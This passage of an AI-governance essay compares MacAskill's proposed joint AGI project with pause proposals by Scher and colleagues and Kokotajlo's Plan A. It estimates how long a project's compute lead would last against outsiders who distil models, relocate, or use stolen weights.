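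Their worry is stronger because a joint project must train a better model than anyone else has before it can pause, and each time it rebuilds that lead it gets closer to superintelligence. MacAskill acknowledges that the larger training runs he proposes would bring AGI sooner, but says he would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over when to stop and start.

The trade seems sensible if the main dangers are haste, theft and misuse, which a single guarded project could reduce, but bad if nobody could control the resulting model however carefully they worked. Still, Scher and colleagues don't rule out a joint project forever, since one of the conditions they suggest for ending their ban is a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution.

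Even if outsiders could catch up within a year, a joint project might still be better than leaving things as they are. Several leading companies are now close together, so one that stopped alone could lose its place within months. Anyone who agrees with MacAskill about the value of a few months should see a one-year lead as a clear improvement. Readers who agree with Scher and colleagues should accept the objection that outside capability defeats the project's purpose, but they would also reject a project that no outsider could ever catch.

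### Outside capability as protection

Some people want capable developers outside any single project. *AI 2027* co-author Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues now recommend Plan A, under which superintelligence would arrive around 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely" rather than a secret race. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that these companies would reach comparable levels, so no project would build an overwhelming lead. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy chips that the other had added since the deal began.

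Plan A doesn't need a lead, because everyone slows down together and auditors watch the chips. The capability left outside, which critics see as a failure, is therefore part of the plan's protection against concentrated power. But the plan requires much more trust in inspections than a project with a long lead would, and above all it depends on China taking part.

The plan would also have frontier developers publish their architectures and training methods. Axios quotes Kokotajlo as wanting openness about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check the work. Publishing a joint project's methods would shorten its lead. If its secret methods made each FLOP three times as valuable, the lead would be ln(3P/L)/ln a years, and publishing them would shorten it by ln 3/ln a years. That is one year if *a* is 3 and about six months if *a* is 10. The project could show its methods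 to outside inspectors without publishing them, though this might do little to reassure people who distrust governments.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* also describes open-weight models as a way to prevent concentration of power. Older open-weight models would limit what the project could charge, but they would do little for a small country facing a project with superintelligence. To restrain such a project, outsiders would need models nearly as good as its own, and then it couldn't pause for long without an agreement that bound them too. The votes, kill switches and split weights in MacAskill's plan avoid this problem because they restrain the project from inside without shortening its lead, but they protect the nine founders much better than everyone else.

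I think diffusion is worth protecting up to a point that depends on how fast AI improves. At the present pace, a lead of about a year would allow a useful pause and still leave outsiders with decent models. If AI began improving itself very quickly, checks inside the project would matter far more.

### What shortens the lead

The table shows how long outsiders would need to overcome a tenfold advantage by taking each step, if nothing else changed.

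| What outsiders do | Catch-up time, *a* = 3 | Catch-up time, *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Train at the legal limit | 25 months | 12 months |
| Also sell products built on the project's model or an old one | 25 months | 12 months |
| Also distil the project's model, for a one-off fourfold gain | 10 months | 5 months |
| Also use AI systems that double the speed of research | 13 months | 6 months |
| Move to a country with no limit, where compute grows fivefold a year | 10 months | 7 months |
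| Use frontier weights that they stole or kept from before the ban | Almost none | Almost none |

Most work on domain-specific models is harmless, except for models that write AI code or design chips. Publishing weights trained within the limit wouldn't help the best outsider, which already has them. But it would let weaker outsiders skip most of the training, and it would spread any dangerous abilities the model had.

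Officials who wanted to protect the lead should therefore focus first on model weights, both the project's own and any that barred companies kept, and then on developers in countries outside the agreement and on distillation. They could leave most product companies alone, since strict rules for those companies would lose a lot of goodwill without letting the project pause any longer.
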